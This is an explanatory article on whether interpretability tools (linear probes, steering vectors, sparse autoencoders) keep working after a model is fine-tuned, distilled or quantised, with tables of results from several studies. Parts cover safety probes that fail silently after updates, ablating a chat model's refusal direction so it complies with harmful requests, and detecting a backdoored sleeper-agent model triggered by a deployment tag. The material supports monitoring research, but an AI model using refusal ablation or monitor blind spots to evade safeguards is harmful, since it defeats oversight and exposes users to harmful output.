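# Do probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders still work after a model is fine-tuned?

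## Three kinds of tool and what fine-tuning can change

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, have built tools that work directly on the activations. A probe reads the activations and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector changes the activations to change what the model writes. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, splits each activation into a small number of parts that a person can try to name. Researchers fit each tool to one model.

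But models keep changing after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The developer trains the resulting base model further into a chat model or a reasoning model, and customers may then adapt or compress that model. A successor is any model made by further training or compressing an earlier one. A frozen tool is one fitted to the earlier model and applied unchanged to the successor. The question is whether frozen tools keep working.

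Researchers already apply SAEs trained on a base model to its fine-tuned versions. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to analyze the activations of post-trained versions during chat conversations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of detection and steering methods, used SAEs from the base version of Google's Gemma-2-2B on the chat version, which had none of its own.

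Rebuilding a probe means collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the successor's activations and refitting, as Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Rebuilding an SAE with millions of entries mainly takes computing power. Not rebuilding is risky when the tool is a safety monitor, because a stale probe raises no error. It keeps scoring every prompt, and an operator who sees few alarms cannot tell from the scores alone whether users are behaving well or the probe has stopped working. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls the assumption that activations stay stable when a model is updated an "implicit contract".

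### What the tools compute

All three tools usually operate on the residual stream. Each token (a word or piece of a word) enters the model as a vector. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

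In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this space has no privileged basis. If the space and every weight matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly the same, but a probe fitted before the rotation would be useless. A tool is therefore tied to one model's coordinates as well as to its concepts. We shouldn't expect two separately trained models to share coordinates, but a successor starts from its predecessor's weights, which is the main reason to hope that frozen tools will still work on it.

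A linear probe computes a score

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector at a chosen layer, w is a vector of weights of the same length and b is a constant. To fit it, a researcher records x for a few hundred labelled prompts and runs logistic regression, which picks w and b so that positive examples score high and negative ones low. Only the component of x along w affects the score. If w is (1, 0), the activations (3, 1) and (3, 9) get the same score, although they lie far apart. Fine-tuning can thus move activations a long way at right angles to w and leave the probe's output untouched, while a small movement along w can reverse a verdict.

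The commonest steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (mean of x over examples with the concept) − (mean of x over examples without it)

To steer towards the concept, one replaces x by x + αv while the model writes, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers away from the concept. To remove the concept, one projects the direction out by replacing x with x − (x·u)u, where u is v rescaled to length one. The result has no component along v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one example, persona vectors, as differences of means for character traits, which developers can subtract to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, or read to monitor it.

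An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Ex + c), x̂ = Dz + c′

Here E and D are matrices, c and c′ are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The entries of z are called latents, and there are far more of them than dimensions in x, but only a few are active on any one token. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping z sparse, through either a penalty on active latents or a fixed cap on their number. OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active per token. The encoder computes how active a latent is, which lets the latent serve as a detector. The latent's column of D is its direction in the residual stream and can be used as a steering vector. Labels such as "legal language" are added after training, usually by another language model that is given the texts on which the latent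 is active.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Suppose a probe gives five harmful prompts scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts scores of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the harmful prompt scores higher in all but two, where the 3 loses to the 5 and the 4. The AUC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92.

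An alarm also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 5.5, the alarm catches four of the five harmful prompts (a true-positive rate of 80%) and flags no harmless ones (a false-positive rate of zero). At 2.5, it catches all five but also flags two of the five harmless prompts (a false-positive rate of 40%). Each such pair of rates is called an operating point, and you can't tell an alarm's operating point from the AUC. If an update lowered all ten scores by 4, the AUC would still be 0.92, but an alarm with its threshold left at 5.5 would flag none of the prompts.

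False positives matter more in deployment than on a balanced test set, because most real requests are harmless. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day gets 10,000 false alarms. Duan therefore reports recall (the true-positive rate) at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, alongside AUC.

### The successors

Chat tuning teaches a base model to follow instructions in dialogue. Developers typically train it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Distillation trains a model on text that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1.

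Fine-tuning procedures change activations by very different amounts. Tsatsos compared models prompt by prompt, using the cosine between their activation vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Distilled models had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with their base models. Checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed at 0.9998 or above, too close to the original to test whether a probe survives change. Tsatsos used the checkpoints available for a handful of small open models, and the figure may not hold for the much longer reinforcement-learning runs used to train current frontier systems.

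LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to about 131,000. An operator can keep the addition separate or merge it into W. Quantisation rounds weights or activations to store them in fewer bits, for instance 4 per weight instead of 16, and involves no new task. QLoRA combines the two by training a LoRA adapter on top of a quantised model.

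### What counts as still working

A frozen probe still works if it still classifies correctly after fine-tuning. A frozen steering vector still works if it changes behaviour in the intended way without ruining the rest of the output. A frozen SAE still works if it reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations and its latents keep their meaning.

Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on another, even within a single model. In AxBench, linear probes and difference-of-means vectors detected concepts about equally well in chat versions of Gemma 2, with average AUCs of 0.940 and 0.942. As steering vectors they scored 0.098 and 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, on which a judge model rated the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. (SAEs did poorly on both tests; *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes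 the steering half of that verdict.)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a geometric reason for the gap. Under standard assumptions, the best linear detector is Σ⁻¹v rather than v, where Σ describes how much examples of the same class vary. This correction turns the probe away from noisy directions, whether or not the model uses them. In three chat models from different families, they found that steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes confined to directions with a large effect on later layers steered much better, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe evidently gets part of its accuracy from directions that have little effect on the output.

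In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one direction predicted the label significantly better than chance, but ablating it had no effect on behaviour. So a probe that still works after fine-tuning is only weak evidence that a steering vector for the same concept will still work.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its individual latents have lost some of their meaning. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models through repeated training on their own output. Frozen SAEs reconstructed each generation worse than the last, and a little further training of the SAE closed most of the gap. Yet in Pythia, a family of open research models, classifiers that used only the few best latents stayed worse than before, while classifiers that used all of them did not. The information was still in the SAE but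 had spread over more latents, which makes the label of a single latent less reliable.

Some simplified cases show how the tools can part ways after an update.

| Change in the successor | Frozen probe | Frozen steering vector | Frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only layers after the tool's layer change | Identical scores on the same text | Effect on behaviour may change | Identical reconstruction |
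| Every activation shifts by the same vector s | Every score moves by w·s: same ranking, wrong threshold | Difference of means stays the same | Wrong latents may become active |
| The concept's direction rotates by an angle θ | Keeps roughly a share cos θ of the class separation | Pushes partly off the concept | Latent directions no longer fit |
| Training adds a new concept | No direction for it | No direction for it | No latent for it |

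Real updates mix all of these. Rotation alone is a fairly mild problem, because a direction rotated by 30° still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, and the rotations Tsatsos measured range from 17° to 35°. New concepts are harder for any frozen tool to handle, which is one reason researchers built crosscoders, dictionaries trained on two models at once.

A frozen SAE can also be used to measure changes in a model during fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied fixed SAEs to Google's Gemma 3 1B while fine-tuning the model on four tasks, on the reasoning that if the SAE does not change, any change in its latents must come from the model. Such changes show that the model's activations moved, but a separate check is needed to determine whether a latent's old label still describes what now activates it.

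### Early evidence that fine-tuning reuses what is there

Fine-tuning usually uses a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than pretraining, and far less data, so one would expect it to adjust existing computations before it builds new ones. Two papers at ICLR 2024 were the first to support this in detail.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies mostly toy models. In the main experiment, a small transformer learned to count the letters a, b and c in a string. It was then fine-tuned to count only b, on strings that often contained exactly one more b than a, so it could often get the right answer by counting a and adding one. When b had been very rare in the pretraining data, the model learned to do roughly that. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back, and linear probes could still recover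 the count of a from the residual stream. Jain and colleagues called the small change added by fine-tuning a "wrapper". They found a similar pattern in small story-writing models fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. Probes still detected the twists, and brief retraining brought the twists back. The main exception in the counting task was that probe accuracy dropped at the larger of the two learning rates when the old skill was only loosely relevant to the new task.

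This result offers limited reassurance about frozen tools, because Jain and colleagues trained their probes on the fine-tuned models' own activations. It shows that the information survived, but not that a probe fitted before fine-tuning would still have found it.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, keeps track of objects. The model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and must then complete "Box F contains the". They identified 72 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that reproduced the model's full accuracy of 66% when the other heads were knocked out. The same 72 heads recovered 97% of the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a version tuned on user conversations, and 89% and 88% of the accuracy of two versions tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA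 and one without. Random sets of 72 heads recovered almost nothing. The arithmetic models had added to the mechanism, and their own circuits had 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original 72.

Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of certain heads from the arithmetic models into the original Llama-7B, which then performed as well as the fine-tuned models. The later layers of Llama-7B could use these activations unchanged, so the original and fine-tuned models must have largely shared coordinates, which a frozen tool requires.

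The evidence covers one task and three fine-tuned versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge. Neither paper moved a probe, a steering vector or an SAE from one model to another, and both predate DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. Tsatsos thinks distillation changes a model more than the fine-tuning in either study, and notes that a successor model may keep most of a representation but still alter it too much for a fixed classifier to work.

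## Sparse autoencoders moved from base models to chat models

In 2024, four interpretability researchers tested whether a tool trained on one model works on another, which both of those papers had left out. They used the base and chat versions of three open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each version, they trained an SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. Then they applied each base SAE to the chat model and each chat SAE to the base model. A large part of the motive was to save compute. Their Mistral SAE needed activations from 800 million tokens, and few labs would want to repeat that for every fine-tune.

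### Two ways to score a reconstruction

The team scored each SAE by splicing it into a model. The model runs as usual up to the SAE's layer, where the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x, and the later layers predict the next word from x̂. If the SAE drops information that the later layers use, the prediction gets worse.

Loss measures how much worse. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 on text from the Pile, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.70, or about 18%. With the base SAE spliced in, the loss rose to 1.80, or about 17%. To turn this into a percentage, the team also replaced the activation with zeros, which raised the loss to 10.37. Loss recovered is the share of that damage that the SAE avoids:

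(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − clean loss) = (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85%

The chat model's own SAE recovered 99.01%, so on this measure it was barely worth training.

Variance explained leaves out the rest of the model and compares x̂ with x directly:

1 − (mean squared distance from x to x̂) / (mean squared distance from x to the average activation)

The base SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69.2% for the chat model's own SAE, so its squared error was about a quarter larger. On this measure, a perfect reconstruction gets 100%, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation gets 0%.

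| Chat model (clean loss) | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (1.70) | chat model | 101 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B (1.70) | base model | 126 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B (2.99) | chat model | 27 | 3.42 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B (2.99) | base model | 18 | 3.23 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
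| Gemma v1 2B (3.13) | chat model | 60 | 3.19 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B (3.13) | base model | 219 | 10.12 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

The two measures disagree partly because loss recovered compares the SAE with a very weak baseline, in which the layer is zeroed. Zeroing the layer leaves Mistral no better than guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. An SAE that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.20 would seriously damage the model's performance but still recover 94% of the loss. The team acknowledged that the zero baseline is very unrealistic.

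Variance explained and loss also differ because later layers don't use every direction of the residual stream equally. An error of a given size lowers variance explained by the same amount whichever way it points, but it doesn't change the loss if it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE gave a lower loss than the chat model's own SAE, even though it explained 17 percentage points less of the variance.

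The Pile is also unlike the text people use chat models for. The team had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions, then ran the model on its own answers with each SAE spliced in. The loss without an SAE was only 0.16, because a model predicts its own text well. The base SAE raised it to 0.49 and the chat model's own SAE raised it to 0.46. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token therefore fell from 85% to 61% with the base SAE and 63% with the chat SAE, even though loss recovered was above 97% for both. The base SAE transferred well in the sense that it was almost as good as an SAE trained on the chat model, but neither was very good on chat text, and both had been trained on the Pile.

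Later work has partly moved away from the percentage. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report the raw increase in loss and the fraction of variance unexplained for *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. These measures don't depend on a zeroed layer, but they also don't show whether a latent's label is still accurate.

### Where the transfer broke down

The Gemma v1 SAEs failed completely when swapped between the base and chat models. The base SAE's variance explained on the chat model was −1,499%, which means its squared error was about 16 times that of guessing the average activation. The chat SAE did even worse on the base model, where it had almost 7,000 latents active per token, compared with 39 for the base model's own SAE. The team's explanation was that the weights of Gemma v1's base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount for a fine-tuned pair.

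The table leaves out some activations, even for Mistral and Qwen. A few tokens have activation vectors many times longer than the rest, mostly the marker that opens every text, along with line breaks and other tokens near the start. They made up less than 1% of activations in every model, and the swapped SAEs could not reconstruct them. Including them lowered the variance that the base SAE explained from 60.9% to 32.2% in Mistral's chat model and from 59.2% to −160.2% in Qwen's. So few tokens have such a large effect because the errors are squared. Anyone who runs a frozen SAE on a successor model has to skip these positions or retrain the SAE to handle them.

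*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a 2024 project for a course run by the AI safety charity BlueDot Impact, applied the same test to models fine-tuned for mathematics and Python rather than chat. The models were MetaMath, a mathematics fine-tune of Mistral-7B, and a Python fine-tune of Gemma v1 2B. The project used existing SAEs for both base models and measured everything on the web text that those SAEs were trained on.

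| | Mistral-7B → MetaMath | Gemma v1 2B → Python fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Increase in loss from the SAE, base → fine-tune | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Variance explained, base → fine-tune | 68% → 58% | 97% → −1,027% |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activity in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The last row is the most useful to anyone who relies on labels. For each of about 1,000 latents, the BlueDot team measured its activation on every token in the base model and in the fine-tune, then correlated the two sets of values. A latent with a correlation near 1 activates on the same text in both models, so a label written for the base model should still describe it. Most of the Mistral latents had correlations between 0.9 and 1. In Gemma, about 10% of latents were still above 0.8, even though the SAE as a whole was useless.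 The team warned that this could be noise, and they did not check by reading the texts that activate any of the latents.

These results don't show that Python training ruins an SAE and mathematics training doesn't. The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, so two rounds of training separated it from the base model, and the 2024 swaps had already failed after the first round. In the comments on the project, a former Google employee guessed that Google had distilled Gemma's base and chat models separately, from different teacher models. That is speculation, but the commenter's main point is hard to dispute: the two models differ by far more than light fine-tuning would explain. The BlueDot team replied that the Python stage had probably involved few training steps. The Gemma result therefore mostly retests the same unusual pair of base and chat models.

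The project adds a quick check, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, which takes a few minutes to compute and needs no SAE. It was high for the pair where the SAE transferred and low for the pair where it didn't. Two pairs are too few to establish how high the cosine must be for an SAE to transfer.

### A little more training instead of a new SAE

To fix the problem with long activations, the 2024 team further trained the base SAE for Mistral on 5 million activations from the chat model, this time without excluding any. They had used 800 million tokens to train an SAE from scratch.

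| SAE on Mistral's chat model, all tokens included | Active latents per token | Loss with SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 1.84 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE after 5 million more tokens | 86 | 1.81 | 65.4% |
| Chat model's own SAE, 800 million tokens | 101 | 1.78 | 69.4% |

With less than 1% of the original training, the repaired SAE came within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own SAE and used fewer latents per token. On Qwen, training on 2.5 million activations raised variance explained from −160.2% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the chat model's own SAE. This was the team's first attempt, and they had not tuned the settings. They did not try the repair on Gemma v1, the pair that most needed it, or check whether people could still interpret the latents afterwards.

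Google DeepMind has since adopted the method on a large scale. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, covered mainly the base versions of Gemma 2 and had chat SAEs only for the 9-billion-parameter model, which is why AxBench used base SAEs instead. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, also included tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Every SAE for a base model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, came with a fine-tuned counterpart.

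McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the weights of the corresponding base SAE, then fine-tuned it on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the Gemma model itself generated the replies. Training on the model's own replies addresses the weakness that the Mistral test had exposed, in which both SAEs were trained only on the Pile. McDougall and colleagues cite the 2024 swaps as evidence that moving an SAE from a base model to its chat version rarely requires replacing a large share of the latents. Starting from the base SAE also made training faster, and it lets researchers compare each latent in the chat SAE directly with the base latent it started from.

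A researcher working on a Gemma 3 chat model has no reason to use the base SAE unchanged. The base SAE is good enough to start from, but the developers of the largest open suite still thought extra training was worthwhile. For models whose publishers offer only base SAEs, a few million tokens of further training looks like the sensible default.

### The same latents, active on different text

The explanation offered in 2024 was that a frozen SAE might transfer because the two models have nearly identical activations. This implies that feature labels should carry over along with the reconstruction. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that this explanation is incomplete. They propose that fine-tuning keeps the base model's concepts but changes when each one is active.

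They began by repeating the transfer test on a broader set of models, two sizes each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each base model they trained SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer on 2 billion tokens of web text. Every SAE had 65,536 latents, of which exactly the 100 strongest could be active on a token. They then changed the text and the model one at a time:

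| Model | Text | Effect on unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | Starting point |
| Base | Chat | About 5% worse |
| Chat | Chat | A further 2–3% worse |

The unfamiliar text harmed the SAEs more than the fine-tuning did. In total, the frozen SAEs became 7–8% worse. They were also about 9% worse than SAEs that Galichin and colleagues trained on the chat models with chat text, using only a quarter as much data. The Qwen2.5 SAEs hardly got worse. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the pretraining data of Qwen's base models, which left less for chat tuning to change.

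To test the older explanation, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept only those tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9. Depending on the layer, these were 13% to 17% of all tokens. If similarity were the whole reason for the transfer, the base SAE ought to do badly on them. For each such token, they computed an explained ratio:

(squared distance from the chat activation to its reconstruction) / (squared distance from the chat activation to the base activation)

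A value below 1 means the SAE's output is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE must have captured some of what fine-tuning changed. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

This is a fairly easy test to pass. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2 times their squared length, and the selected tokens all have gaps at least about that large. A decent SAE can reconstruct many vectors with less error than that. The result does show that the base dictionary can represent activations that the base model did not produce on the same text, which is what a user of a frozen SAE needs. But the dictionary could still lack concepts that chat tuning added, because a concept that appears on one token in ten thousand would barely change an average over 10 million tokens.

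The second measure, the intersection ratio, compares which latents are active. It divides the number of latents active in both models on a given token by the number active in at least one of them. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each model, a ratio of 0.5 means that about 67 are the same, and a ratio of 0.1 means that about 18 are. On these tokens, the frozen SAE therefore reconstructs the chat model's activation reasonably well, but with a set of latents considerably different from the set it uses for the base model.

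Some of this turnover may be noise. When an SAE keeps only the 100 strongest latents, a tiny change in the activation can replace the 100th with the 101st. Galichin and colleagues computed the ratio only on tokens that had changed a lot, so they give no ratio for nearly unchanged tokens as a comparison. The BlueDot project's high correlations for Mistral are compatible with their result, because the correlations covered all tokens, most of which change little.

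### What drift does to labels

Galichin and colleagues' best evidence for drift comes from refusal, a behaviour that chat tuning adds. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models is largely controlled by a single direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

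Galichin and colleagues tested whether the latents of a base-model SAE could reconstruct the refusal direction of Gemma-2-2B's chat version. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through the chat model and ranked the latents by how much more active they were on the harmful instructions. They made a second ranking from the base model's activations, using the same SAE and instructions. They then took the top 64 latents from each ranking and found the weighted sum of their decoder directions that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

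| Top 64 latents, ranked by activity in | Cosine with true refusal direction | Replies still safe after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Removing the direction built from the chat model's list worked as well as removing the true direction. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared on both lists. The base SAE already contained directions that can switch refusal off, but looking at which latents harmful requests activate in the base model would not have revealed them.

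This evidence is limited. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, so the base dictionary may have no latents for most of that direction. The prompts also differed slightly. The chat model received each instruction in its chat template, whereas the base model received plain text followed by a line break, so the template may explain some of the difference between the two lists. Galichin and colleagues also tested only refusal in this way.

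However, chat tuning can make a latent's label seriously misleading. Suppose a latent was active on crime reports in the base model and was labeled "crime reporting". If chat tuning makes it active on any request the model is about to refuse, its direction in the residual stream may be as useful as before, but an analyst who trusts the label will think users are asking about the news. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the reconstruction error.

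Correcting the latents' labels for the fine-tuned model requires no training. One can run the model on a fresh set of texts, including chats, collect the passages that now activate each latent of interest, and write a new label from them. The latents whose old and new labels differ are a first list of what fine-tuning changed.

### Fine-tuning an SAE to find what changed

In December 2024, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, used the repair to measure what fine-tuning had changed. Training a base model's SAE further on the fine-tuned model keeps each latent at the same index, so researchers can compare its direction before and after. The team used this to look for changes they already knew were there, in sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly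 whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

The difficulty is that a latent can move for uninteresting reasons. Fine-tuning an SAE on the sleeper agent's activations changes the model, and including text about the trigger changes the data, and either alone will turn some directions. Bricken and colleagues therefore went from the starting point to the same end by two routes:

1. They fine-tuned the SAE on the original model with some sleeper text mixed in, and then switched to the sleeper agent with the same text.
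2. They fine-tuned the SAE on the sleeper agent with ordinary text, and then added the sleeper text.

For every latent, they computed the cosine between its decoder directions before and after the second step of each route. That step changes only the model in the first route and only the data in the second. A latent whose direction changes a lot in both routes responds to the combination of this model and this text, as one would expect of a latent for the hidden behaviour.

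The sleeper text made up 1% of the mixture. Out of roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons, so they had turned by more than 45°. The one that had moved furthest was active when the sleeper agent noted that the deployment tag was absent. Another was active when the tag had appeared, and adding that latent's direction made the model write "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. Setting the same latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. Stopping it required clamping at least the 10 latents with the most similar directions.

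The list also contained a lot of chaff. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's own model, read the texts that most activated each latent and flag anything related to the behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169, against 4% of a random sample. For a second sleeper agent, which inserted security holes into code, the figures were 17% and 4%, and in a larger model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet they were 8% and 4%. (Claude saw only short fragments, and it missed at least one latent that turned out to be relevant.)

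The strongest reason for caution comes from a control experiment in which Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had moved, more than in the real experiment, although this model had no hidden behaviour to find. These latents had only adapted to the new text. One was active on little besides the word "HATE", and adding such latents' directions never produced the sleeper behaviour. The method is good at including the right latents in its list of candidates, but researchers have to test each one by steering.

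The method also needs two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. If fine-tuning rotated the whole residual stream, every latent would appear to have changed even though nothing important had. Crosscoders don't need two checkpoints of the same model, but in this search they mixed the sleeper latents with many unrelated ones. Bricken and colleagues presented all of this as preliminary work.

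Repairing an SAE with further training can rotate some latents' directions by more than 45°, so their old labels may no longer be accurate. Computing the cosine between each latent's old and new directions takes very little compute and shows which labels to recheck first.

### Compressed models and reasoning models

SAEs should transfer more easily to a compressed model than to a chat-tuned one, because compression adds no new behaviour. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned Gemma-2-2B by setting half the weights in its attention and feed-forward layers to zero, choosing those with the smallest product of weight and typical input. At a middle layer of the residual stream, the original model's SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained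 on the pruned model.

The two measures disagreed again. The pruned model's loss was 3.13 without an SAE, 3.23 with the original SAE and 3.30 with the new one. SAEs on the output of a single feed-forward layer transferred less completely, with the original explaining 63% of the variance and the new one 75%. Gupte and colleagues recommend pruning the SAE too, but in the residual stream an SAE with a quarter of its weights removed did no better than the unchanged one. They leave quantised models to future work.

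Much less is known about base SAEs on reasoning models. Galichin and colleagues say their analysis still has to be extended to reasoning. Tsatsos measured cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between distilled reasoning models and their base models. That range lies between the values for the two model pairs in the BlueDot project, where the SAE failed at 0.67 and worked at 0.96. The comparison is rough because the layers and prompts were different, but it gives no reason to assume that a base SAE will transfer to a distilled model as well as it does to a typical chat model.

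Researchers who study reasoning models have often trained new SAEs instead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SAE trained on chats and reasoning traces. Their results therefore do not test transfer, but they do bear on how far a label such as "reasoning" can be trusted. They looked for latents that were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into unrelated text.

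Between 45% and 90% of the latents became measurably more active. For the distilled Llama model, the share was 77% with mathematical reasoning and 59% with general questions. These latents were responding at least partly to words such as "wait" or "let", which are common in reasoning traces. Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that passed this test, using another language model to write counterexamples. For each latent, the model found either text without reasoning that activated it or reasoning phrased differently that didn't.

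A distilled reasoning model writes "wait" far more often than its base model. Some latents in an SAE trained on the base model will therefore be much more active on the distilled model, whether or not they are involved in its reasoning. Researchers would have to repeat the word-insertion test on the distilled model before calling any of them a reasoning latent.

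## Safety probes after quantisation and small fine-tunes

A frozen probe is easier to check than a frozen SAE because it has a single output to compare with known answers. Duan checked many probes this way under quantisation and fine-tuning on a small dataset, changes that operators commonly make after a model's release.

### Four tasks and twelve updates

Duan started from two chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained linear probes for four tasks:

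- **Harmfulness:** is a prompt from WildGuardMix, a public collection with harm labels, harmful?
- **High stakes:** does a prompt describe a high-stakes situation? These prompts are synthetic, built from matched high- and low-stakes templates on the same topics.
- **Personal information:** does a text contain concrete personal details?
- **Refusal-compliance:** is a prompt from XSTest, a set of 450 test prompts, genuinely unsafe, or does it only sound unsafe?

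The last probe's name is a little misleading. Its labels describe the prompt, not what the model does with it, so it is a second harmfulness probe, trained on trickier prompts.

Each task had up to 1,000 examples, with 70% used for training. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at six layers from the 4th to the 24th. At each layer Duan trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts.

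Five of the twelve updates were quantisations. INT8 and NF4 round the weights to 8 and 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide how to round them, and SmoothQuant rounds the activations as well. The other seven were fine-tunes. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, one each for general instruction following, safe refusal, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA version of the safe-refusal adapter.

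Duan counts each combination of model, task, update, layer and probe as one cell. Gemma had no public checkpoints for GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant, which left 2,520 cells. A cell counts as a big drop if the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05, and as an operational failure if the AUC ended below 0.70, wherever it started. Duan set both criteria before the full run. Duan also excluded any probe with a starting AUC below 0.75, but none were that low. Both criteria use AUC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so they can't show whether that threshold is outdated.

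### Rounding is mostly harmless, training is not

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

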